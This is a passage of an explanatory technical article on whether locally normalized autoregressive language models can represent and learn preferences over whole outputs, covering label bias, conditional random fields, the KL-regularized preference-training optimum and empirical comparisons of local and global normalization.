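# Can locally normalized autoregressive models learn preferences over whole outputs?

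## What is local normalization, and what is a preference over a whole output?

Local normalization builds a probability distribution over sequences, such as sentences, out of many small distributions, one for each position. The language models behind chatbots work this way. They produce text one piece at a time, and at every step the probabilities of all the possible next pieces sum to one. People who use such a model mostly care about the whole output, such as whether an answer is honest, a plan would work, or a picture makes sense. Developers now train language models on judgments like these about finished outputs. It is not obvious that a model that chooses one piece at a time can learn them.

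### One token at a time

Engineers call the pieces tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, often with around 100,000 entries. One special token means "stop here". Write x for the prompt and y for the output, with y₁, y₂ and so on for its tokens. The chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution, splits the probability of the output into a product:

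p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A model that generates text this way is autoregressive. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the string "The best". Its toy model assigns a probability of 0.04 to "The" as the opening word, 0.13 to "best" after "The", and 0.22 to the stop token after "The best". The probability of the whole string is therefore 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22, or 0.001144.

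The factors come from a function called the softmax. At each step the network reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. For example, if there were only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum 11.11, and the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This division is the local normalization, and a model that performs it at every step is a locally normalized model. Sampling from such a model is easy. We draw a token, append it to the text, and repeat until we draw the stop token.

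Only differences between scores at the same step affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three scores above changes nothing. Scores at a later step can therefore divide up the probability that a prefix (the text so far) has already received, but they cannot reduce it. Researchers in structured prediction, the older field concerned with outputs such as tag sequences and parse trees, traced a defect called label bias to this property. Label bias is the inability of a locally normalized model to lower the probability of an earlier choice when later input is evidence against it.

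A set of valid next-token distributions may not define a probability distribution over finite texts. Cotterell and colleagues describe a coin whose first toss is fair but which, after landing heads, always lands heads again, so half of the probability goes to a sequence that never ends. Setting a maximum length and forcing the stop token at that limit prevents this. The discussion below assumes such a limit.

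### One score for the whole sequence

The alternative is to score complete sequences. Let R(x, y) be any function that assigns a number to a prompt and a finished output, higher for better. A globally normalized model turns the numbers into probabilities in one go:

p(y | x) = exp R(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = the sum of exp R(x, y′) over every possible output y′

This is also a softmax, but its alternatives are whole texts. The terms for such models come from statistical physics. The negative of the score is called the energy, so low energy means high probability. The model is called an energy-based model, and Z is the partition function. This form is convenient for specifying preferences. Cotterell and colleagues remark that scoring entire sequences is often easier than specifying a probability distribution. The scoring network can also read the output in both directions, because the whole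 text is available when it computes the score.

The partition function Z is hard to compute because it has a term for every possible output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^T sequences of length T. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and an output of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, that is 10^500 terms. (Including shorter outputs adds only about 0.001% to the count.) For the same 100 tokens, a locally normalized model needs 100 sums of 100,000 terms each, or ten million terms in all. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes the partition function as often unknown and intractable to compute.

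Sampling is also harder, because the model assigns probabilities only to complete texts, so we can't start by drawing a first token. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that start from some sequence and repeatedly alter it at random so that the sequences visited eventually follow the right distribution. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, point out that in practice nobody runs these methods to convergence, so the samples never exactly follow the model's distribution. It is still easy to compute how much more probable one given output is than another, because Z cancels when we divide their probabilities.

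### Preferences that belong to the whole

A whole-output preference is a ranking or score of complete outputs that need not be a sum of separate scores for their tokens.

Suppose a buyer asks about a used car and receives this answer: "The car passed its safety inspection in March. It has had one owner and no accidents." Both sentences are true, but the car failed a second inspection in June, and the buyer comes away with a false belief. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, lists "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis" among the forms of deception a model should avoid. Neither sentence in the answer is at fault on its own, because the same two sentences would have been honest if a third had mentioned the June inspection.

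Plans fail in a similar way. A museum tour at two o'clock may be a good choice, and so may a boat trip at two o'clock, but a traveler can't do both on the same day. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests travel and shopping plans against constraints of this kind, where limits on time, distance and budget apply to the whole plan. The strongest model tested scored 85.8 out of 100 on travel with partial credit, but only 35.0% of its travel plans were correct throughout. These figures date from January 2026 and are no guide to current models, but the gap between them illustrates how one scheduling conflict can ruin a plan that meets nearly every other requirement.

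With images, the parts may each look right and still not belong together. *Imag-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging image generators, includes a picture that satisfies the prompt's requirements about position and lettering and shows a person with an extra arm. Each arm might pass on its own; the trouble is the number of them. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for detecting errors in edited images, checks for light sources whose directions contradict each other, which again nobody could find by looking at one object. A coherent scene, as Lin and Wang (2026), in *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?*, put it, is "more than plausible local texture". They separate the two by having generators draw a scene as scattered jigsaw pieces, so that the parts must form one picture although none of them touch. All the generators in their study drew the scenes well in one piece,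 and none managed it with the pieces apart. (The test does not isolate the effect of normalization, and bears here only on the distinction between matching neighbours and forming a whole.)

Some properties of an output do add up token by token. Length is one, and so is a penalty of one point for every exclamation mark, because each mark subtracts a point wherever it stands and whatever comes after it. The score of the plan with the museum and the boat cannot be a sum of this kind. In a simple version, each activity takes place in the morning or the afternoon, and a plan scores 1 if the two are at different times and 0 if they clash. If each choice had a fixed score and the plan's score were the sum, the two workable plans (museum in the morning with boat in the afternoon, and the reverse) would together score 2, and the two clashing plans would together score 0. But each pair of plans uses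 each of the four possible choices once, so the same four numbers would have to sum to both 2 and 0, which is impossible.

If a token's score may depend on all the text before it, every preference can trivially be written as a sum by giving the last token the score of the entire output and every other token zero. Blondel and colleagues use this device to cover arbitrary rewards. It doesn't change the choice a model faces in the middle of an output. Whether "The car passed its safety inspection in March" is a good opening still depends on what the rest of the answer will contain. Researchers call this dependence of the present choice on the possible continuations "lookahead".

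### From comparisons to a target distribution

Nobody can write down a formula for whether an answer misleads, so developers estimate the score from human choices. People see two complete answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their picks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one, which is to start with a language model that has already had some training on good answers and add a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for the whole answer.

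A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to the picks. It sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at

exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

which is a softmax over just two complete answers. If the rewards are 2 and 1, people should choose the first answer about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible; the loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice. According to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), this has become the default way of training reward models on pairwise preferences. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so 12 and 11 would do as well as 2 and 1, and a reward has no meaningful zero.

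According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number per answer captures them, that only reward differences count, and that it makes no difference who the annotator is. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of one number to each answer can reproduce those preferences. Annotators also disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. These problems limit how well the reward records what people want. They would remain under any kind of normalization, so they are separate from whether a language model can learn the reward it receives.

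The language model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token given the text so far, is the policy, written π below. It would be natural to adjust π until its average reward is as high as possible. Korbak and colleagues explain what is wrong with that: the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, and would do so even if the reward were a perfect record of human preferences. The reward model is also only accurate on text of the sort it has seen. So developers keep the policy near a reference model, p_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training, and maximize

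average of r(x, y) over outputs from π − β × KL(π, p_ref)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes π for differing from p_ref.

The policy that maximizes this KL-regularized objective has an exact formula, and the derivation, which follows the one that Rafailov and colleagues give, is short. Put both terms under one average and take out a factor of −β. The objective becomes

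−β × average of log [π(y | x) / (p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is positive but does not sum to one over all outputs. Let Z(x) be its sum, and let q be the denominator divided by Z(x), which makes q a proper distribution. Substituting Z(x) × q(y | x) for the denominator gives

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, q)

Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, all that remains is to make KL(π, q) as small as possible. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore π = q, that is,

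q(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model in the museum and boat example gives each of the four plans a probability of 0.25, workable plans earn a reward of 1, clashing plans earn 0, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(r/β) is 7.39 for a workable plan and 1 for a clashing one. After normalization, each workable plan has probability 0.44 and each clashing plan 0.06. This policy scores about 0.72 on the objective, and the unchanged reference model would score 0.50. A policy that never produced a clash would score 0.65, because it would add more divergence penalty than reward compared with the policy that scores 0.72.

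The optimum is a globally normalized model. Its score for an output is r(x, y)/β + log p_ref(y | x), and its partition function sums over all complete outputs. Dai and Du call this form, a base distribution reweighted by an exponentiated energy, a residual energy-based model. The form is the same whatever the source of the reward. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula in another way and applies it to both human preferences and automatic checks of correctness, but warns that practical algorithms optimize only approximations to the objective.

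By the chain rule, the log-ratio inside the objective's divergence is a sum of one log-ratio per token, so the penalty can be applied token by token. The reward, however, is usually given once, at the end of the output, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

Blondel and colleagues ask why anyone would train a model when the optimum is already known. They answer that the formula doesn't help produce text, because sampling from it again means dealing with the 10^500 alternatives. Developers want a model that can write, so they train an autoregressive one. The last line of the derivation shows that maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the divergence from q, so preference training fits a locally normalized model to a globally normalized target.

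### Four questions

According to Korbak and colleagues, this can go wrong in two ways. The target may fail to capture what people want, or the model may fail to approximate the target. The second failure has several possible causes, and people tend to conflate them when they argue about local normalization, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

Whether next-token probabilities can represent the preference depends on whether there are any locally normalized probabilities whose product equals the target for every output.

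The right probability for the next token depends on the soft value of each resulting prefix. A prefix's soft value is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over all its continuations, weighted by their probability under the reference model. A network may not be able to compute the right probability, even approximately, because it has a limited amount of computation.

A model has to learn a preference over whole outputs from a finite number of comparisons or rewards, each given to a complete output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, while reinforcement learning rewards the policy's own outputs. Both methods have to turn these comparisons or rewards into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens.

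Does sampling respect them? Users see generated text, and the procedure that picks tokens may depart from the probabilities that the model has learned.

A network may be unable to compute probabilities that exist mathematically, and training may fail to find them even if the network could compute them. Blondel and colleagues prove an exact correspondence between autoregressive and energy-based models, but list as a limitation that their equivalence result for training ignores optimization and approximation errors.

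## What is label bias, and does it affect models that read the whole prompt?

People often cite label bias as the reason a model that normalizes at every step could not learn a preference over whole outputs. Researchers identified it in systems that label sequences, such as speech recognizers and programs that tag each word of a sentence with its part of speech. Many of these systems make each decision after reading only part of the input. A chatbot has the whole prompt before it writes its first token, so the older result may not apply to it, depending on what causes label bias.

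### A state with one exit

Léon Bottou described the problem in his 1991 doctoral thesis, and *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) named it label bias and explained it with an example adapted from the thesis. A small program has to decide whether a string of letters is "rib" or "rob". Both words begin with r, and after reading r the program can move to either of two states. One state leads only to the rest of "rib", the other only to the rest of "rob". The program is a maximum entropy Markov model (MEMM), which at each state computes a softmax over the possible next states, given the current letter.

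Suppose that 60% of the words in the training data were "rib". After r, the program gives the "rib" state a probability of 0.6 and the "rob" state 0.4. The next letter is o, so the answer should be "rob". But each state has only one exit, and a softmax over one option always returns 1, however badly the letter fits. The probabilities therefore stay at 0.6 and 0.4, as they would if the letter were i, and the program outputs "rib" every time.

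Bottou called this "conservation of score mass", meaning that a letter can affect where the probability at a state goes next, but not how much there is. States with several exits have a milder form of the problem. If one exit gets nearly all the probability regardless of the letter, the letter makes little difference.

Lafferty and colleagues proposed a globally normalized model, the conditional random field (CRF), as a remedy. It keeps the same states, but the weights of the transitions out of a state need not sum to one. A path's score is the product of its weights, and dividing it by the sum of all paths' scores, called the partition function, gives the path's probability. In the example, let the first step have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 as before, and let the second letter multiply a path's weight by 7.39 if it fits and by 1 if it doesn't. When the letter is o, "rib" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6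 and "rob" scores 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96, so "rob" has a probability of 0.83. The partition function takes little compute in a simple CRF like this one, because each weight involves only two neighbouring labels and an algorithm can add up all the paths without listing them. This shortcut isn't available for a language model, because its scores depend on the entire preceding text.

To test the remedy, Lafferty and colleagues generated data from a noisy version of the rib-and-rob machine, in which each state produced its proper letter with probability 29/32 and each other letter with probability 1/32. After training on 2,000 samples, the CRF had an error rate of 4.6% and the MEMM 42%. The difference was much smaller on real text. With 45 parts of speech to choose from, the MEMM mistagged 6.37% of words and the CRF 5.55%. Adding a few facts about spelling, such as whether a word ends in -ing, lowered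 the MEMM's error rate to 4.81%, a larger improvement than global normalization gave without them. The CRF with the same facts reached 4.27%.

Bottou had also considered keeping the local normalization and merging the two states that follow r, so that the program does not have to choose between the words until it reads the letter that distinguishes them. Lafferty and colleagues object that merging states is not always possible, and that even when it is, the number of states may explode.

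### The theorem about partial input

*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor et al., 2016) states the label bias problem as a theorem, credited to *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive* (Smith and Johnson, 2007). A tagger reads input symbols x₁ to xₙ and produces decisions d₁ to dₙ. The score for decision dᵢ can be any function of dᵢ, the earlier decisions and the first i input symbols, but it can't depend on later symbols. A local model applies a softmax to these scores at every step. A global model adds the scores and normalizes once, over all sequences of decisions. Under the theorem, global models can represent every distribution that local models can, and some that local models can't.

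Global models can represent every distribution that local models can, because a global model can use the logarithms of a local model's probabilities at each step as its scores. These scores add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Since the probabilities of all sequences already sum to one, the partition function is 1 and the global model defines the same distribution as the local one.

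For the other half of the theorem we need a distribution that no local model can represent. Andor and colleagues imagine a language with only two sentences. The input "a b c" has the correct tags A B C, and "a b e" has the correct tags A D E. So the right tag for b depends on the symbol after it. A local model computes

p(A B C | a b c) = p(A | a) × p(B | A, a b) × p(C | A B, a b c)

p(A D E | a b e) = p(A | a) × p(D | A, a b) × p(E | A D, a b e)

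No factor can exceed 1, so the first line is at most p(B | A, a b) and the second at most p(D | A, a b). These two numbers come from the same softmax. The tagger has read "a b" in both cases and given the tag A in both cases, and B and D compete for the same total of 1. Hence

p(A B C | a b c) + p(A D E | a b e) ≤ 1

whatever the scores are and however the model learned them. If the two sentences are equally common, the best fit gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5. Reading c or e comes too late, because the final factor can at most leave the product as it is.

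A global model can give both correct tag sequences a probability close to 1. Suppose it scores a sequence by adding α for each pair of neighbouring tags that occurs in the two examples, and α for each match between a symbol and a tag that occurs there. These scores depend only on symbols that the tagger has already read. Given "a b c", the tags A B C score 5α, from two pairs and three matches. Every other sequence scores at most 4α. The tags A D E, for instance, score 4α because c never occurs with E in the examples. With five tags there are 124 other sequences of length three, so the probability of A B C is at least 1/(1 + 124 × exp(−α)), which is above 0.99 when α is 10. The same bound holds for A D E given "a b e". The two probabilities therefore sum to almost 2, which is impossible for the local model.

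Letting the local model read one symbol ahead would fix this example, but the model would still fail on "a b b c" and "a b b e". In general, a tagger that reads k symbols ahead fails when b occurs k + 1 times in a row, because at the first b it can read only as far as the last one. Smith and Johnson prove that no finite lookahead is enough.

The gap disappears when every decision can depend on the whole input. The relevant probabilities are then p(B | A, a b c) and p(D | A, a b e), which come from two different softmaxes, so both can be 1. By the chain rule, a product of such factors can equal any distribution over tag sequences given the input, as Andor and colleagues note. The theorem that people cite against local normalization therefore applies only to models that must assign tags before they have processed the whole input.

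Models that generate the input as well as the labels also behave differently. The classic example is the hidden Markov model, an older kind of tagger in which each state produces a letter at random. With the noise rates from the experiment above and the 60:40 split between the words, if the second letter is o, the path for "rib" gets 0.6 × 1/32 and the path for "rob" gets 0.4 × 29/32, so "rob" has a probability of 0.95. All the probabilities in this model are locally normalized, but the letter still affects the result because a path loses probability when one of its states would rarely produce the observed letter. A MEMM takes the letter as given and assigns no probability to it.

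Smith and Johnson prove a more general result, that weighted and probabilistic context-free grammars can represent the same distributions, both over sentences together with their parse trees and over trees given a sentence. In a weighted grammar each rule can have any positive weight, while in a probabilistic one the weights of all the rules for expanding the same symbol must sum to one. To convert a weighted grammar into a probabilistic one, we multiply each rule's weight by the total weight of all the ways to expand the symbols it produces, then renormalize. A similar step works for language models. Smith and Johnson conclude that if a CRF does better than a hidden Markov model with the same features, the training method must be responsible.

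*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) disagrees in part and argues that label bias also affects models of plain text, which have no separate input. In its example, "tea" gets the same score after the wrong verb form "like" as after the correct form "likes". That is true of a local model, but it does no harm if the model already gave "like" a low probability when it chose the verb. Zhu, Hiemstra and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison Of Local And Global Undirected Graphical Models*, offer some practical evidence that a tagger can do without a global partition function. They multiply locally normalized label probabilities by factors for how often neighbouring labels occur together, which can be greater than 1. Their tagger labelled 94.2% of words correctly, compared with 93.3% for a CRF, and trained in about three seconds, while the CRF took twelve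 days.

### Tagging and parsing with less input

Andor and colleagues tested the theorem's practical importance on several tasks. Their models used beam search, which extends each partial output by one step, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring results, and repeats. They approximated the partition function by summing over the outputs in the beam. In part-of-speech tagging, where the network could read three words to either side of the current one, average accuracy over eleven test sets was close, at 97.30% for the local model with beam search and 97.47% for the global model. In parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, the local model with beam search scored 93.59% on newspaper text and the global model scored 94.61%.

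Without access to words further on in the sentence, the local parser with beam search fell almost 12 points, from 93.07% to 81.35%. The global parser lost less than half a point and scored 93.60%. We should expect this from the theorem. In English, the words that settle how a phrase attaches often come after it, and the local parser could not use them to lower the probability of a choice it had already made.

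The remaining difference of about one point between the parsers with lookahead is harder to interpret. Andor and colleagues suspect label bias there too, and it may well contribute, since the parser's features cover only the neighbourhood of the current position. But the global models were also trained by comparing the correct output with the wrong ones in the beam, while the local models were trained only on correct outputs. A fair test of normalization has to separate its effect from the effect of this difference in training.

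### Giving the model the whole input

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, designed such a test. They trained local and global models with the same smoothed version of beam search, so both learned from search errors. The first task was supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,284 detailed grammatical categories. One version of the tagger read the sentence from left to right, so its decision on each word depended only on the words up to that point. Another read the sentence in both directions, so each decision could use the whole sentence.

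Both versions started from a model with ordinary training. Goyal and colleagues tried a standard model and a "self-normalized" one, which had learned to produce scores whose exponentials sum to nearly one before any division. The self-normalized start suits global training better because removing the division then changes little. With this start and partial input, the global tagger scored 85.50% and the local one 83.35%. With the whole sentence, the local tagger was slightly ahead, at 92.78% to 92.63%. Reading the rest of the sentence improved the local tagger's score by more than nine points, and global normalization brought no further improvement.

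The other task was translation from German to English, scored by BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The model read the whole German sentence before it wrote anything. The best global model and the best local model tied, so global normalization had no overall advantage in this comparison. Which kind scored higher depended on the start. From the self-normalized start, the global model reached 29.27 BLEU and the local model 27.71. From the standard start, the local model reached 29.28 and the global model 26.24.

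Goyal and colleagues attribute the 1.6-point difference from the self-normalized start to a second kind of label bias, caused by the search. Suppose the beam holds two partial translations, a good one and a bad one. In a local model, the probabilities of the bad one's extensions must sum to one, so some of them may still score well enough to push good candidates out of the beam. A global model can give all the bad one's extensions low scores. This difference would disappear with exact search. It arises from training and searching with a small beam (three candidates in their translation experiment), so it can affect how well a model learns without limiting what the model can represent.

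Speech recognition offers an even cleaner comparison, because the same recognizer can work on a finished recording or on live speech, which is called streaming. *Globally Normalising the Transducer for Streaming Speech Recognition* (Van Dalen, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with the phrases "mail order" and "nail polish". The first words sound nearly alike, and a streaming recognizer has to assign them probabilities before it has heard the second. If "order" is the only word that can follow "mail" and "polish" the only one that can follow "nail", then each second word has a probability of 1 whatever the sound, as in Bottou's example of a state with one exit, and hearing it cannot change the first guess.

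Variani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework*, trained recognizers on 960 hours of read speech. They compared streaming recognizers, which receive only the audio so far, with recognizers that receive the whole recording. They removed every part of the network that would have behaved differently in the two modes, so the modes differed only in whether the network received the later audio. They also made each score depend on no more than the last two characters of output, which let them compute the partition function exactly. On clean recordings, global normalization cut the streaming recognizer's word error rate from 4.9% to 3.8%. The recognizer that received the whole recording had an error rate of 2.8% with either kind of normalization. Global normalization thus closed about half of the gap between the two.

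Van Dalen criticizes this design because restricting the model's memory and vocabulary to make the sum computable reduces accuracy. Van Dalen's baseline, a locally normalized model without these restrictions, had an error rate of 3.55%, already lower than that of the best streaming system of Variani and colleagues. Van Dalen kept this stronger model and approximated the partition function with a list of likely transcripts. Global normalization still lowered the error rate by a relative 9 to 11% and closed almost half of the gap to a recognizer with access to the full audio.

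Streaming recognizers can also reduce label bias by waiting. A model that can emit several characters for one slice of sound can hold back its output and catch up later. When Variani and colleagues limited their locally normalized recognizer to one character per slice, its performance fell by about 35%. Waiting has the same effect as merging the states after r, but it delays the output.

*A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tests models that read a whole question and translate it into computer code. Global normalization helped a little on two small datasets, where the networks were trained from scratch. For example, accuracy on questions about flights rose from 75.63% to 76.32%. Global normalization made no difference on a larger dataset of database queries, where the network had already been trained on a large amount of text. The theorem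 can't explain the small gains, because it doesn't apply to models that read the whole input. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network learned its step-by-step probabilities well enough to need no correction. But they changed both the data and the network, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

The table collects the results that allow a direct comparison. Higher is better except for speech, where the figures are error rates.

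| Task | Partial input, local | Partial input, global | Whole input, local | Whole input, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supertagging, standard start, % correct (Goyal and colleagues) | 83.90 | 83.93 | 93.76 | 93.73 |
| Supertagging, self-normalized start, % correct (Goyal and colleagues) | 83.35 | 85.50 | 92.78 | 92.63 |
| Clean speech, % word errors (Variani and colleagues) | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
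| Harder speech, % word errors (Variani and colleagues) | 11.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Translation, best model of each kind, BLEU (Goyal and colleagues) | – | – | 29.28 | 29.27 |
| Database queries, % correct (Huang and colleagues) | – | – | 73.79 | 73.69 |

When the models read the whole input, the largest difference in any row is 0.15 points. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the figures don't measure how a modern chatbot would perform. But the theorem holds for networks of any size, and the experimental results are consistent with it on when global normalization should help.

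### Exposure bias

Teacher forcing, the usual way of training an autoregressive model, gives the model the true preceding text at every step and trains it to predict the next token. When the model later generates text, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Collobert, Hannun and Synnaeve (2019), in *A Fully Differentiable Beam Search Decoder*, point out that such a model is never exposed to its own mistakes during training and may not cope with even small ones. This problem, called exposure bias, is often listed alongside label bias. Both can make an early error damaging, but they have different causes.

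We can separate label bias from the effects of the training method by changing the training and keeping the normalization the same. Goyal and colleagues did this with the left-to-right tagger. It got 77.76% of the categories right with teacher forcing and beam search, and 83.90% after training on the results of its own search, with the softmax still in place. So a large part of what might have passed for label bias was due to the training method. But this kind of training can't remove the limit in the theorem, because the inequality for "a b c" and "a b e" holds for every possible setting of the scores. Andor and colleagues make the same point about methods that teach a parser to recover from its own errors.

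The distinction between label bias and exposure bias matters for preference training. Reinforcement learning addresses exposure bias directly because it rewards the model's own outputs, but the model remains locally normalized.

### Empty translations and dull replies

Researchers have also blamed label bias for neural translation models' tendency to favor translations that are too short. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a model's single most probable translation of each sentence, and for more than half of the sentences it was the empty string. Beam search usually misses this output because stopping immediately is less probable than other first steps. A wider beam misses it less often, so a better search can produce worse translations. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, had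 traced both the short translations and the harm from wide beams to label bias, and found that adding a small bonus to the score for each word largely fixed both problems.

An empty translation can be more probable than a good one even if the model rarely produces it. Suppose a model gives the stop token a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and gives each of the 20 tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the empty one is more probable. But sampling from this model produces an empty translation only about once in a thousand attempts. The rest of the probability is spread over a very large number of other translations, many of them good.

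These models read the whole source sentence, so the theorem does not explain the result. A softmax can give the stop token a probability of a billionth at the first step as easily as a thousandth. If nobody translates a sentence with an empty output, 0.001 is an error in what the model has learned, and searching for the most probable output magnifies it. A globally normalized model with the same probabilities would have the same most probable output. Global training may still help by teaching the model different probabilities. Goyal and colleagues' global translation model, with the self-normalized initialization, produced output 96% as long as the reference translations, compared with 92% for the local model.

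Andor and colleagues found a similar failure in a system that shortens sentences by deleting words. In one example, beam search with the local model deleted the whole sentence. The local model gave this empty output a probability of 0.16, but gave only 0.13 to the sensible output it produced by taking the best decision at each step. The global model gave the empty output a probability below 0.0001. Label bias in the strict sense may have contributed to the failure, because the system read only a window of words around the current one before making each decision.

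*Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2020) extends the idea to conversation. With beam search, dialogue models tend to give replies such as "What do you do for a living?" no matter what the other person said. Wang and colleagues argue that a local model favours words that few other words can follow. Many names can follow "Mr", and each gets a small share of the probability, so a reply that contains "Mr" gets a low score.

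Researchers trained a model on more than ten million Reddit conversation turns and then on a smaller, cleaner set. They tested it by ranking the actual human reply among 50 generic sentences according to the model's scores. The human reply came 44.7th on average, far worse than the 25.5 they report for a random order. They then trained the model to score whole replies, using the average of the raw scores before the softmax, and to rank the human reply above replies found by beam search. The average rank improved to 35.1, still worse than chance. Human judges, who rated replies from 0 to 2 for being specific and sensible, gave the original model 0.71, the retrained model 1.15 and real people 1.53.

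Wang and colleagues also show that the model itself scores dull replies above human ones, so the search is not at fault. But their model reads the conversation before it replies, so this isn't the label bias of the theorem either. Suppose that there are a thousand good replies to a message, each specific and each with a probability of 0.0009, and one bland reply with a probability of 0.02. The bland reply is more than twenty times as probable as any of the others, although 90% of samples would be specific. Those probabilities may correctly describe how people talk, and a globally normalized model that learned them would also rank the bland reply highest. The ranking test similarly favours generic replies, because Wang and colleagues chose its 50 generic sentences for their high probability under another language model. The better ratings show that training on whole replies can improve a dialogue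 model, but not that the softmax was the original limitation.

### What remains for a chatbot or an agent

A chatbot can use the entire prompt for every token of its reply, so the inequality for "a b c" and "a b e" doesn't limit a single reply. The model can't take back a token it has written, but no new evidence arrives from outside while it writes. If an opening sentence leads mostly to bad answers, the right probability for that opening is already low when the model chooses it. Whether the network can work out that probability depends on computation and training.

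Outside evidence does arrive between turns. A user replies, or an agent (a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or booking a ticket) gets a result back from a tool. Suppose that a passenger asks an airline's agent when a flight leaves, and the agent states a time before it has looked up the timetable. The flight leaves at nine or at eleven, and nothing in the conversation favours either. Then

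P(states nine | timetable says nine) + P(states eleven | timetable says eleven) ≤ 1

for the same reason as before. The agent writes its message before the result arrives, so its probability of stating nine is the same in both cases.

Global normalization does not help here. The global tagger does better than the local one because it can read c or e before it outputs any tags. Similarly, a globally normalized speech recognizer can change "mail" to "nail" once it has received "polish". It would lose this advantage if it had to output each word immediately, without revising it. The agent has already sent its message, so the order of events limits every policy, however it is normalized.

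Suppose we apply the formula for the optimal policy to the whole exchange, message and timetable together. The agent's message and the timetable are each nine or eleven, independently and with equal probability, and a match earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the formula gives each of the two matching combinations a probability of 0.44, as in the museum and boat example, so message and timetable agree 88% of the time. No agent can achieve this, because the timetable will match whatever it writes only half of the time. The formula reaches 88% by changing the probabilities of the timetable as well as those of the message, but the agent controls only the message. A target for an agent therefore has to leave the probabilities of outside events unchanged and be the policy that does best with the information available at each step.

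The agent can still delay the choice until it has the evidence, as Bottou suggested for "rib" and "rob". It can look up the timetable first, or tell the passenger that it is checking. If it has already stated the wrong time, it can send a correction, and the passenger may still catch the flight. But the wrong message remains in the exchange, so a preference that penalizes the agent for it will still do so after the correction.

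## Can next-token probabilities represent any preference over whole outputs?

Next-token probabilities can represent any preference over whole outputs if each token's probability may depend on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, and if nothing limits how complicated that dependence can be. This follows from the chain rule of probability, but the chain rule alone doesn't explain what the next-token probabilities have to take into account. Blondel and colleagues (ICML 2026) give a formula for this, in which a token's score equals its immediate reward plus the soft value of the prefix it leads to.

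The distribution to represent is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, which is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this optimum follows from the objective, whichever training algorithm developers use. So whether next-token probabilities can represent it doesn't depend on the algorithm either.

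### From whole outputs to single tokens

Suppose a language has two tokens, a and b, and every output is two tokens long. The reference model gives each of the four outputs probability 1/4, and β is 1. The exponentiated rewards of aa, ab, ba and bb are 6, 1, 2 and 3, so the rewards are 1.79, 0, 0.69 and 1.10. We multiply each exponentiated reward by 1/4 and divide by the sum of the products, which is 3, to get target probabilities of 6/12, 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12.

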